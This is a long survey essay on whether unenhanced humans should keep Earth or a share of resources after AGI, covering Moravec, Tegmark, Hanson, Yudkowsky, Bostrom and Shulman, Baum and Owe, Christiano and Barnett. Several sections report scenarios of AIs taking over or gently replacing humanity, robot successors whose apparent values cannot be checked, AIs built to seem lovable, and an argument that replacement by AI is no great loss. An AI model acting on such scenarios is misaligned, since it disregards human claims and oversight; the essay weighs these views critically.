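# Should unenhanced humans keep a protected place, such as Earth, after AGI?

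## What the question asks, and the first answers, 1993 to 2017

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at every kind of intellectual work. Once it exists, some people will presumably want to remain unenhanced humans, with biological bodies that need food and land, alongside minds that can do far more with the same matter and energy. Writers disagree about whether those people should have anything reserved for them, how much, on what moral grounds, and what would stop others from taking it.

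The energy in food illustrates the conflict. An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on roughly 100 watts, of which the brain uses about twelve, according to the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) in *Life 3.0*. If engineers ever matched the brain's efficiency, the energy in one person's food would run eight digital minds. World energy use, which includes heating and transport, is some 2,400 watts per person, enough to run two hundred. Tegmark expects the first human-level machines to draw more than twelve watts and then to help design more efficient ones. Nobody knows what the eventual ratio will be, but the argument hardly depends on it, provided that digital minds have lives that can go well or badly. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, whoever has it. On that view, the well-being of the digital minds that the same energy could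 have supported counts against every human meal. The opposing view is that people keep a right to their food even if someone else would benefit more from it.

An unenhanced (or baseline) human is a biological human whose mind has not been uploaded, merged with a machine or radically altered. People with glasses or pacemakers still count as unenhanced. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware, either an AI or an emulation of a human brain. A posthuman is a being that descends from humans, by upload or enhancement, and has capacities far beyond any human's. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom later added the term super-beneficiary for a being that derives well-being from resources more efficiently than any human can.

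It also matters whether humans are to keep a reserve or a share. A human reserve is a place, such as Earth or the Solar System, set aside for unenhanced humans and closed to other uses. A human share is a fraction of all resources, wherever they lie. Earth is so small a part of those resources that humans could own a vast share without owning Earth. Seth Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, cite estimates of at least a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way and at least a hundred billion galaxies. If a civilization starting from Earth could reach only one galaxy in a hundred, a human share of one billionth would still come to at least a hundred billion stars. But its owners could lose Earth if somebody else had a better use for the planet. People with a reserve would keep their home but have no room to grow. A reserve also needs someone to keep intruders out, whereas a share needs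 institutions that go on recording who owns what, and its owners can usually sell it.

### Keeping a territory

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known version of his answer in his book *Robot* (1998). In Baum and Owe's summary, AIs and enhanced humans pursue their goals away from Earth and leave ordinary humans to theirs. Moravec described the institutions in more detail in an earlier essay, *The Age of Robots* (1993). He expected robots to reach human competence by 2040 and to take over all work soon after. Humans would tax the robot companies and pay themselves the proceeds as a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age until it reached birth. Only humans would vote. Moravec had few qualms about keeping far superior machines in permanent service, since engineers could build them to enjoy it. Each company's software would contain corporate law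 as built-in motives. Police clauses would make lawful companies act together against an outlaw, and antitrust clauses would make an overgrown company split.

The same essay sets terms for leaving Earth. People on Earth may improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human bounds. Anyone who wants more must give up legal standing as a human, along with the pension, the vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return, they get complete freedom in space and a severance payment big enough for a homestead there. Moravec called these people Exes, and used the same word for company divisions in space whose parent firms had failed.

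He justifies all this on grounds of safety. A person rebuilt as an extensible robot might damage the planet, on purpose or by accident, so such beings have to grow somewhere else. He does not argue that humans have a right to Earth or that it is their fair share, and the essay gives little reason to keep the Exes from returning if the danger can be managed.

Even on Moravec's own account, it is doubtful how long the arrangement would last. Exes redesign themselves without human voters to direct them, and the built-in laws come to constrain them less. Space is also more competitive than Earth and develops faster. Entities there absorb neighbours that fall behind, and Moravec thought this might routinely happen to people who waited too long to leave Earth. He suggested that the police clauses might grow into a planetary defence, but companies bred for obedience and slowed by taxes would then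 face rivals with neither handicap. In a 1995 Wired interview, excerpted in Elon University's collection of predictions, he described an orphaned research division turning into "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife", a serious problem for the pampered retirees on Earth. Even if the defences held, The Futurist (1999) noted in its piece on *Robot*, humans might have the status of animals in a nature preserve, or of pets.

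Novelists imagined similar divisions of territory. In Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997), Baum and Owe recount, Earth belongs to a variety of biological and enhanced humans, while disembodied intelligences live in simulated worlds on hardware scattered through the Solar System. Nobody invades Earth, but a burst of gamma rays from colliding neutron stars ruins its biosphere, a hazard for any reserve confined to one planet. Charles Stross reversed the arrangement in *Accelerando* (2005), where advanced AIs take Earth and the inner Solar System and the humans have to move out.

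In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark, who is also president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, describes twelve possible aftermaths of the race to AGI. The scenario he calls the libertarian utopia has the most detailed human reserve. It has three kinds of zone. Machine zones contain factories and computing centres but no biological life, and all the superintelligent minds live there. In mixed zones, humans mingle with robots, uploads and cyborgs. Human-only zones ban enhanced organisms and machines with general intelligence at or above human level. The small minority who choose to live in human-only zones lead lives much like today's, without most of the poverty and disease, and understand little of what happens elsewhere.

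Only property rights protect these people. The AIs have agreed among themselves to a system whose one rule is respect for private property, and the rule covers humans too. The human-only zones exist because groups of humans agreed early on never to sell land there to non-humans. In the mixed zones, most landowners sold the machines a small part of their land in return for a permanent guaranteed income.

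Tegmark doubts that this would last. He sees no reason why a balance among superintelligences should survive for millennia without a merger or a takeover, or why machines that need nothing from humans should honour human property rights. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had speculated that AIs would respect humans for having given rise to them. Tegmark replies that this assumes machines would feel human gratitude, and that humans show no such gratitude to DNA, which gave rise to them, when they use birth control to keep it from being copied.

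Tegmark's other doubt is harder to answer, because it applies even if the AIs keep to the rule. A superintelligence can persuade landowners to sell by offering them a life of luxury, or encourage political campaigns to lift the ban on sales. Even a committed opponent of technology may sell a field to save a sick child. Birth rates may also fall among educated and well-entertained people, which Tegmark thinks could end the human species within a few millennia without any interference from AIs. So secure ownership would not be enough to preserve a reserve. Its founders would have to bind their own descendants by making the land impossible to sell, and even then too few children might be born to sustain the population.

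In the zookeeper scenario, humans own nothing. An all-powerful AI keeps some of them because doing so takes few resources and they are curious to look at, as people keep pandas. Their protection depends on the AI's interest in them, and Tegmark points out that zoos serve the visitors' happiness more than the panda's. He also describes a friendly AI reaching the same outcome after its designers tell it to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy. It houses them in a happiness factory with virtual reality and drugs, then puts the rest of Earth to other uses. Anyone drafting a guarantee for humans could take a warning from this, since a promise about numbers and contentment doesn't cover freedom or land.

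In the descendants scenario, AIs gently replace humanity, and no place is set aside for humans. Every person gets a lovable robot child who seems to adopt the family's values, a worldwide one-child policy shrinks the population, and the last humans think they are the luckiest generation ever. Their only protection is that they are treated well until they die. Tegmark worries that nobody could check whether the robot children really held the values they seemed to adopt. He compares any promise about their later conduct to a will with no one left to enforce it, and observes that over billions of years this outcome differs from outright conquest only in how the last humans feel.

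The institute put these scenarios to the public. Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, reported on the first 14,866 people to answer. The questions included whether they wanted AI "far beyond human level", who should be in control if it arrived, whether they wanted life to spread into the cosmos, and which of the twelve scenarios they preferred. The survey drew more than 50,000 people in 2017, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018). The institute published the results as charts, which it updated as answers came in. The results are poor evidence of what the public wants. Anyone could take part, and the page advertised the book, so the sample presumably overrepresented people who already followed the subject.

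The wording of the scenarios is also a problem. Respondents could consult a cheat sheet in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017). Its single sentence on the libertarian utopia describes humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexisting peacefully "thanks to property rights", but omits the human-only zones. It describes humans lamenting their fate in the zookeeper scenario, and calls the descendants "worthy" and the human exit "graceful" in the descendants scenario. A vote for any of these would not show whether the voter wanted a human reserve.

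### Living off capital

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described a future in which humans have investment income instead of a guarded territory. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that the first machines able to replace human workers are emulations, or "ems", which are software copies of particular human brains, scanned in enough detail to behave as the originals did. Most ems are copies of about a thousand very productive people. They live in a few hot, dense cities and do all the work. Humans live far away, "mostly enjoying a comfortable retirement on their em-economy investments". Hanson describes this as a forecast and does not recommend it.

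The retirees' comfort comes from growth. Hanson's em economy doubles about every month, while the present world economy doubles about every fifteen years, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. An investor whose wealth doubled every month would own 4,096 (2¹²) times as much after a year; at today's rate the same gain would take 180 years. But retirees who spend part of their returns while others reinvest everything will own a shrinking share of the total. They would get richer every month but become less able to outbid others for things in fixed supply, such as land. In Tegmark's mixed zones, too, goods are cheap but land is astronomically expensive.

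Rich and idle humans would look easy to rob. Hanson argues that the institutions the strong use to keep peace among themselves may also protect the weak. Ems need enforceable contracts and property to deal with one another, and older ems retire to a slow, vulnerable existence much like the humans'. Taking the humans' property would therefore set a precedent that many ems would have reason to fear. A separate dispute arose over whether property would survive once human labour is worth nothing.

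The promise is harder to judge because ems experience time much faster than humans do. Hanson thinks the em era might last only a year or two before something stranger follows, but a typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, so that period would feel to ems like several millennia. The retirees need their titles to hold for perhaps two years, during which ems would have to respect the claims of slow strangers for what feels to them like longer than most human legal systems have existed. In an interview, *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), Hanson said that ems would leave the rest of Earth to humans "at least for a while".

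Hanson also told Klein that humans would "collectively" be rich, but every human would have to retire, including those who own nothing. Competition would push em wages down to about what it costs an em to exist, which would hardly buy a human's food. Someone without capital would depend on charity, family or the state. Hanson advised everyone to get assets or insurance before the transition, because it could take as little as five years.

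Moravec had also seen that capital protects only the people who already have some, but he thought a majority without capital would vote to change the system before it let hereditary owners dominate them. He also passed on a suggestion that James Albus, an automation specialist at the US National Bureau of Standards, made in the early 1980s, to give every citizen stock in trusts that own the automated industries. Adding this to Hanson's picture would turn it into something like a universal human share.

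Hanson compares the retired humans to the foragers and subsistence farmers whom industry pushed to the margins. His colleague Bryan Caplan, in a review at Econlib (2016), called this a bizarre use of "marginalized" and asked readers to imagine foragers who owned 90 percent of the industrial world's financial assets and housing. Caplan is right that such owners would not be marginal in any ordinary economic sense. The comparison also shows how heavily the scheme depends on the law to protect property, since the industrial world never felt bound to honour foragers' titles on that scale.

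### Growing up at a human pace

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, cared less about what humans would own than about who would decide their future. In 2004 he proposed a goal for a superintelligence, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agreed. It would set Earth aside for humans only if people would want that under those conditions, so the programmers would not settle the matter in advance.

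Yudkowsky's fun theory, a series of posts on what makes a future worth living in that he finished in January 2009, is more definite about what humans stand to lose. One of the posts, *Amputation of Destiny*, takes its example from Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a rich and kindly society run by superintelligent Minds. The Culture's human citizens have health, pleasure, long lives and almost anything they ask for. They also want to feel useful, but they can't be, because a Mind does everything better. Yudkowsky thinks inventing little roles for them doesn't help. He sees two remedies: keep superintelligences from competing with humans, or give human-level minds a different emotional makeup.

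He prefers that people already alive stay the main characters for now. They would become more intelligent at a pace that is good for them and decide later what sort of galaxy to create and who should live in it. In the meantime, the superintelligence looking after them would, if possible, have no subjective experience. It would be a powerful tool rather than a rival, and its builders would avoid the irreversible act of creating a new kind of person.

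Moravec reserves Earth for people who stay as they are. Yudkowsky expects people to eventually grow into Minds themselves, so he protects a head start instead. That head start gives some protection to people who never want to change while most others are still near human level, but less as the others advance.

In his post, he raises the objection that this is too much concern for six billion people, given the vastness of space and time. He replies that concern for the living is exactly what he wants the future to inherit, and that stepping on them would be a bad way to begin. This answers someone who discounts the living because they are few. It is weaker against a total utilitarian, who can share the concern and still ask how much well-being is lost with each year of delay.

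A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's post argues that, among six billion people, someone's ideal pace of development will be very fast. That person would become a Mind early and overshadow everyone else, just as an artificial Mind would have. Preventing this means holding one person back because others aren't ready, which the commenter calls an odd moral stance. Moravec's rule of exile addresses this by requiring the fast developer to leave. Yudkowsky's picture needs a similar limit, on how fast people develop or where they may live, but the post doesn't supply one.

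Another commenter suggested that Minds would keep humans around for the sake of trade. By the principle of comparative advantage, even a producer who is better at everything gains by letting a weaker one specialize. A reply countered with an example in which a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either. Together they can make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. But if the matter in the human could go into a second Mind, the two Minds could make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. Trade protects the weaker party only while nobody can turn that party's resources into a stronger producer, and the calculation about food and watts describes a world in which somebody can. The reply doesn't affect Yudkowsky's own argument, which never relied on humans being useful.

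### Merging instead

Advocates of merging with machines hoped to make a reserve unnecessary. According to Tegmark, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted that technology would replace the digestive and endocrine systems, the blood and the heart by the early 2030s, and upgrade the skeleton, skin and brain over the next two decades. Moravec had argued for merging in 1988 on the grounds that a long life has little point if one spends it listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. Elon Musk helped found the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016 partly so that people could keep up with AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 blog post that a merge was probably the best case for humanity.

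If everyone merged with machines, there would be no unenhanced humans left to provide for, but AGI may arrive before people can merge, and some people will refuse to. According to Tegmark, most AI researchers expected purpose-built AGI to come before uploads or enhanced brains, just as aeroplanes came long before mechanical birds. Humans would then face superintelligence unenhanced, at least for a time, and would need some protection until they could merge. Kurzweil allowed for people who refuse when he supposed that AIs would spare natural humans out of respect. Altman's 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* goes further and predicts that many people will choose to live much as they do now, while at least some connect themselves to machines. If that is right, staying unenhanced will be an ordinary choice, and the question of what unenhanced people get to keep will remain even after others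 merge.

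## Proposals to set aside a small part for humans, from 2014

The early writers said little about what everyone else would lose if humans kept Earth. Bostrom addressed this in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), while discussing which values to give an AI that might become far more capable than any person. One option is to have the AI work out what is objectively right and then do it. Suppose it concludes that the right act is always the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. It might then turn the accessible universe (everything a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach) into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Everyone would probably die, because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently.

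According to Baum and Owe, Bostrom preferred a compromise that would convert almost everything but keep the Milky Way for humans and other life from Earth. A hundred billion galaxies would still be used for pleasure, so only a tiny fraction of the total would be lost. Bostrom hoped the inhabitants of the reserve would have the chance to become posthumans, so it was not only for unenhanced humans.

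The mathematician Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objected to defending the reserve as a small fraction of the universe. The other galaxies become hedonium either way, so the choice affects only the Milky Way. Reserving it for humans might mean 10²⁴ beings there instead of 10⁴⁵ happier ones. Haggstrom compared Bostrom's reasoning to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He shared Bostrom's preference for the reserve and denied only that someone who gives morality great weight could choose it.

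Haggstrom is right if the person choosing is certain of this kind of utilitarianism and fully in control, because a small fraction of an enormous total is still enormous. The case for the reserve therefore needs another basis, such as doubt about the theory or the need to reach agreement with people who reject it. Bostrom later appealed to both in a paper with Shulman.

### Why digital minds might have the stronger claim

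Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, start from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster". This imaginary creature gains so much more from others' sacrifices than they lose that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Nozick meant it as an objection to the theory. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could build such beings, which they call "super-beneficiaries" because "monster" is insulting. They describe nine ways to do it, so their argument still holds if several fail.

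One is that anyone with spare hardware could copy a digital mind almost at once, while a human baby takes nine months to gestate and many years to raise. The number of digital minds could grow exponentially until they ran short of some resource, and their collective claim would grow too. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, points out that this confuses numbers with efficiency. A huge population could produce most of the world's well-being while getting no more well-being from each unit of energy than humans do. That is a fair criticism of the definition, but numbers still matter wherever people decide things by counting individuals.

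Digital minds would probably also be cheaper to support, since they don't need houses or transport and don't age. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. This ratio is only illustrative, and they offer little evidence about real costs beyond the falling price of hardware.

Digital minds could also run faster, as Hanson's ems do. Chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. Money spent on extra hardware would therefore give an existing digital mind far more life than the same money could give a human. This matters even to people who think morality concerns only those who already exist.

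A wider range of pleasure is the most speculative of these routes. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, but no single meal or mating can improve them nearly as much. Natural selection may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Engineers could give digital minds pleasures as intense as the worst torments, and weaken the boredom that makes human pleasures fade. The forum post's author doubts that the greatest possible pleasure differs between conscious minds, and suspects that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it.

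Few specialists expect individual super-beneficiaries to matter soon. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The sample included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Assuming that the first conscious digital mind would arrive by 2040, respondents estimated how much of all digital welfare ten years later would come from minds with over a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5%, the mean was 23.1% and the most common answer was 0%. Sceptics cited technical barriers, the lack of a commercial motive and the possibility that welfare grows more slowly than computing power. Others thought that even a few such minds could account for most of the total.

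The sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. The question was also about the capacity of single minds, so the low figures are little evidence of how easily digital minds could be copied or how cheap they would be. The survey's median estimate was that digital minds together would match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. Ordinary digital minds could therefore compete with humans for resources well before any utility monster appears.

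### What humans could lose

Once super-beneficiaries exist, total utilitarianism favours them in every use of resources and sets no minimum for anyone else. Shulman and Bostrom accept that, on a simple utilitarian view, humans should hand over everything and perish once they are no longer useful.

Humans could avoid this by never creating such beings. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in 2010 that humans have a reason to oppose the creation of posthumans because posthumans might have stronger claims. Some people also hold that morality is about making people happy and doesn't require us to create more happy people, so leaving super-beneficiaries uncreated would wrong nobody. Neither argument helps once the first super-beneficiary exists.

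People who reject utilitarianism also have a problem, because ordinary ideas of equal treatment could be enough to ruin humans. Suppose the state pays a basic income to everyone whose work AI has replaced, from a fund that can just keep ten billion humans alive. If 990 billion digital minds then qualify, each costing 1/120 as much as a human, an equal payment would give everyone a hundredth of what a human needs, slightly more than a digital mind needs. If the state instead spent the money to keep as many minds alive as possible, it would pay for every digital mind before giving humans anything.

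The forum post's author replies that equal treatment need not mean equal payments. Many states pay disabled people extra because they need more, and few people call this unfair. Humans could get more than digital minds for the same reason. But in the example, meeting everyone's needs would cost over 80 percent more than the fund holds, and every new copy would raise the cost. A human income would last only if somebody limited copying. With one vote each, the digital minds would also control the taxes and property laws that any human share depends on.

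### Dividing the total

Shulman and Bostrom look for a division of resources that both sides could accept. They compare three policies: A gives humans 100%, B gives super-beneficiaries 100%, and C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. A total utilitarian would rate C about 99.99% as good as B. They suggest that C may also be at least 90% as good as A from an ordinary human perspective, because digital minds would create astronomical wealth.

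The value of the human share depends on how much there is to divide. At one part in 10,000, it equals everything humanity has today once total resources have grown 10,000-fold, and a hundred times that after million-fold growth. Until the 10,000-fold mark, humans would be poorer than they are now. Reaching it would take about 200 years if the economy kept doubling every fifteen years, or a little over 13 months at the monthly doubling in Hanson's forecast. To avoid making humans poorer at first, a division that began with AGI would have to let them keep what they already own and take the digital minds' share out of growth.

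The 90% score is less secure, and Shulman and Bostrom don't derive it. They presumably assume that extra wealth matters less to people who already have plenty, but it makes a great difference how much less:

- If human well-being rose in proportion to wealth, C would be worth only 0.01% as much to humans as A.
- Suppose each tenfold increase in wealth added the same amount of well-being. After a million-fold growth, humans would be six such steps above today under A and two under C, so C would score 33%. It would reach 90% only after resources had grown by a factor of 10⁴⁰.
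- If people had no use for more than a hundred times today's wealth, C would score 100% after a million-fold growth.

So the score is plausible for people whose wants level off, and much too high for people who would always like another galaxy. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, from the research group Forethought, treats the second kind of wants, which grow in proportion to resources, as reasonably likely. It recommends that people with such wants jointly pay for things they all value, because other kinds of moral trade work less well for them.

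Even with a lower score, there is a good case for agreeing on C before anyone knows who will win. Suppose that without a deal the outcome will be either A or B. A total utilitarian, who sees almost no value in A, should prefer C if the chance of A is above 0.01%. Someone who cares only about humans, and sees no value in B, should prefer C if the chance of A is below 90%, or below 33% on the less favourable score. Both gain from the deal if the chance of A is between those limits. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* similarly presents partial moral agreement, combined with trade or compromise, as the most likely route to a mostly great future.

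This is a better answer to Haggstrom than pointing out how small the human share would be. His programmer has complete control and, for the sake of argument, knows the true moral theory, so he has nobody to bargain with and nothing to hedge against. Few people are in that position before the outcome is settled. Super-beneficiaries who had already won might be, and Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is making sure the agreement is kept at that stage.

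### Three minimum levels

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, very tentatively propose three minimums for humanity, which they list from the strongest case to the weakest. First, everyone should have a fantastically good life, with the option of becoming posthuman. Second, everyone should have at least a quadrillionth (10⁻¹⁵) of all resources in the accessible universe, assuming no extraterrestrials have a claim to them. Third, incumbent humanity should control a significant fraction of all resources and wealth, such as 10%, broadly distributed.

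| Proposal | Humanity's part of the total | Compared with policy C |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's Milky Way reserve | about 0.000000001% | one ten-millionth |
| A quadrillionth each for 8.2 billion people | about 0.0008% | about one-twelfth |
| Policy C | 0.01% | the same |
| Control by incumbent humanity | about 10% | 1,000 times |

A fantastically good life is not in the table because it is a promise about how people live, and the resources it would take depend on what such a life requires. Almost any moral view could support it. A quadrillionth is well beyond anyone's needs, since it would give each person at least 100,000 stars if a civilization could reach one galaxy in a hundred. Ten percent is more than most people could use for themselves. Its main attraction may be power, because people who own a tenth of everything are harder to push aside than people living on a guarantee. For a total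 utilitarian, it would mean giving up a thousand times as much as C.

None of these minimums includes Earth. But Bostrom and Shulman observe that total utilitarians don't care where or when good things happen, so their influence could go mostly to distant galaxies in the far future. Humans care a great deal about their own planet and the next few decades. Giving humans nearby resources early would therefore take little from what total utilitarians value, and humans would not have to live through poor years before resources have grown 10,000-fold.

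### Whether the division is fair to digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom test their compromise against two principles. According to the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status even if one runs on silicon and the other on neurons. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination extends this to beings that differ only in how they came into existence. An exact emulation of a human brain would have the same status as the person it copies, so excluding it from the human share needs justification.

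According to the forum post, the first principle has a misleading name. It covers only beings with the same conscious experience, so anyone who believes consciousness requires neurons can accept it and still give digital minds nothing.

Limits on copying pass the test fairly easily. Shulman and Bostrom imagine people being able to have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Societies would surely restrict this, perhaps by making parents post a bond to cover each child's needs. They would also stop people from cloning voters to win elections. If humans would accept such rules for themselves, it is fair for them to apply the same rules to digital minds.

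The human share is harder to defend. Greater need can justify giving a human more than an emulation, but only up to the cost of a good life, and 0.01% of an astronomical total is far more than that. Bostrom and Shulman reply that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment, since people may favour their families and must keep their promises. They also allow that society may have to narrow the principles to make an arrangement politically feasible, at which point they are defending the share mainly as a way to keep the peace.

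Shulman and Bostrom also compare humans to minorities that are expensive to support: the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. These examples show that people accept some costs even when the money would do more good elsewhere, but the examples support different conclusions. The elderly and the disabled have a claim based on need, and most taxpayers expect to be old one day, while no digital mind will become a biological human. Supporting the rhinos is more like keeping a reserve for humans, and supporting the royal family is more like protecting hereditary wealth, which many people consider unjust.

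Digital minds might be willing to pay if their makers designed them to be. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and pass that wish on to their successors. They recognize that many people would object to engineering a child's loyalties before birth, but they see two differences between that and designing a digital mind. Parents could leave a child's natural default alone, whereas a programmer has to choose some motives. An engineered child might also have suppressed desires that conflict with the added ones, while a digital mind could be more unified.

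This might keep the arrangement stable, but the minds' agreement can't show that the arrangement is fair if their makers built that agreement in. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent doesn't reliably protect AIs when someone has engineered it, and that nobody should create a mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation. The better defence is that these minds would have very good lives and would give up only one part in 10,000 of their resources.

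### Earth for the life already on it

Baum and Owe make a similar proposal but center the reserve on Earth. Under their Earth-Cosmos Binary, humans and other Earth life would keep the planet and some space around it, while the rest of the accessible universe would go to whatever has the most moral value. They leave open where the boundary would run, what would count as value outside it, and how people would live inside it.

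They find the arguments against favouring one's own species compelling, and they don't claim that humans matter more because they are human. They ask whether anyone should replace all life on Earth with something superior in every morally relevant way. Many people feel both that improvements are good and that the death of everything now alive would be terrible. The division almost fully satisfies both intuitions. Life from Earth would give up expanding into space, but so far it has sent only five probes towards the stars.

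Baum and Owe also consider whether the division could be the best outcome even if no compromise were needed. If preserving what exists has some value, that value is probably highest on a planet full of life, so preservation might outweigh improvement only on Earth. A total utilitarian would reject this argument, because total utilitarianism values preservation only for the well-being it protects.

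Their other arguments concern what could go wrong. People may go to war over whether to build such powerful technology or whose values it should serve, and many of them might accept a plan that leaves Earth alone. The technology might also fail, as when an AI told to maximize happiness fills the cosmos with worthless smiley faces. A protected Earth would then preserve something of value, as long as the failure didn't reach it.

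The main objection is that anyone who would turn a desert into a forest should be willing to improve Earth as well. Baum and Owe admit that they can't definitively reject this. Some environmental philosophers value natural processes even on lifeless planets, and would leave the whole cosmos alone. Baum and Owe reply that hardly anyone would think it good to turn Earth into another dead planet, so it seems clearly good to turn dead planets into Earths. Others want humans and superior beings to live together, but Baum and Owe answer that little of Earth would then survive as it is. They don't resolve how to compare the total value of this plan with that of any other if the future may contain infinite value, since adding or removing a finite amount wouldn't change the total.

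The superior beings could one day face the same choice. As they spread outward, they may discover better methods and have to decide whether to replace what they first built, including themselves. Baum and Owe suggest leaving the first region alone and using the new methods only beyond it. Repeating this would surround Earth with rings of older minds, each with its own reserve.

### A refuge that improves the decision

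*Sanctuary for Humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes promising everyone now alive a permanent refuge on Earth or in the Solar System. Even someone who gives humans no special weight might accept its argument. If humans keep control of AI, they will decide what fills the universe. A future of digital people could be thousands or millions of times better than one of biological humans, but people who expect to die in it are poor judges of it. The promise is meant to help them make a better decision. The accessible universe could contain a septillion (10²⁴) star systems, so giving up one is worthwhile if doing so improves the use of the rest by more than one part in a septillion.

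The promise would reduce bias only if people believed it. It also covers only people alive today, so anyone who cares about their great-grandchildren or the survival of humanity would still have a personal stake in the decision. That concern may be a value they would keep after reflection, and if so, removing the threat to their own lives wouldn't change their minds.

In the comments, one reader distinguishes between letting humans live and letting them keep control of the future, and wants each person to also have a say over a share of the universe. Another replies that shares can be dangerous, because if 0.1% of people want something that 95% strongly oppose, such as torturing copies of a controversial politician, they can do it in their own share. The first reader accepts general laws against such things, so someone would have to police every human share, however far away.

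## The dispute over human claims against AI successors, from 2018

Most of the proposals so far would let humans keep something to secure an agreement, or in case a moral theory is wrong. Neither reason gives humans a claim of their own. If AIs would use Earth better and no longer needed anyone's consent, people who wanted to stay would need another reason to be allowed to.

In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, asked which unaligned AIs, meaning those with goals of their own, would still be good successors. He counted an AI as a good successor if he would rather put it in charge than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI, which tries to do what people want, and a 10% chance of extinction. He was thinking about other stars and galaxies rather than people on Earth, so his test leaves open whether humans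 would keep their planet.

Christiano warned against letting sympathy decide whether an AI would be a good successor. An AI may have feelings that make it wrong to mistreat, yet want nothing worth filling a galaxy with. People who think of AIs as children tend to trust whatever they choose to do, but Christiano thought it just as realistic to think of them as corporations, such as an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of profit. Companies will also be able to make AIs that are very good at seeming lovable. He feared that such an AI could seem more human than humans do, and that anyone who doubted it would look like a monster.

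He argued that some unaligned AIs would still be good successors, basing his case on cooperation between civilizations. In his thought experiment, engineers simulate the evolution of a civilization. Shortly before its people reach our level of technology, the engineers show them the outside world and hand it over. If every civilization did this rather than risk extinction with its own AI, they would in effect swap planets. Selfish civilizations would spoil the exchange by taking a planet without giving one up, so the engineers would first test whether the simulated people would make the same offer in their place. Even selfish engineers might go along, since they can't rule out that they are being tested in a simulation themselves.

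Christiano admitted that the scheme was crazy and hopelessly impractical. A commenter added that predicting how an alien society would behave might be as hard as aligning an AI. But the scheme suggests that a successor without human values could qualify if it were willing to treat others as it would want them to treat it. An AI that pushed humans off Earth because it had a better use for the land would presumably not qualify.

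He still urged people to build aligned AI if they can, because they could then take their time and hand over control later, whereas they might never get control back from an unaligned AI. He guessed that letting an unaligned AI flourish on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost if alignment failed, and said that more thought could move his estimate to zero or above 90%. Given that much uncertainty, the case for waiting is strong, but it only supports keeping humans in control while they think. It would no longer apply if they finished thinking and decided that AIs should have Earth.

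### The case against privileging humans

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, answers Christiano in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. He expects AIs that learn from human data to pick up human ideas of what is valuable, even if alignment fails. He also thinks they may well be conscious, since consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans. If an AI's mind matters morally, he thinks satisfying its desire for paperclips is worth no less than satisfying a human's desire for a luxury watch. He argues that humans aren't especially good at maximizing well-being either. For example, they like to leave nature alone, even though data centres on protected land could support immense numbers of conscious AIs. The same objection would apply to a reserve for humans.

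One reader replied that a utilitarian should still want humans in control, because humans can always let AIs spread later. Barnett answered that only someone who already trusts human values would see this as keeping options open. Another commenter observed that the option has value only if the people who hold it would use it well. Barnett and Christiano disagree about whether they would. Christiano expects people to grow wiser and fill the universe with whatever makes life worth living, while Barnett expects them to spend their resources mainly on their own consumption.

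Barnett cares about the people alive today, but not about the human species as such. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, he calls a preference for the species speciesist, and compares humanity's replacement by AIs to each human generation dying and giving way to the next. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) calls human extinction by AI a "catastrophe of replacement". It argues that eight billion people would die, but the universe wouldn't lose the 10²³ or more lives that could follow, because AIs would build a civilization of their own.

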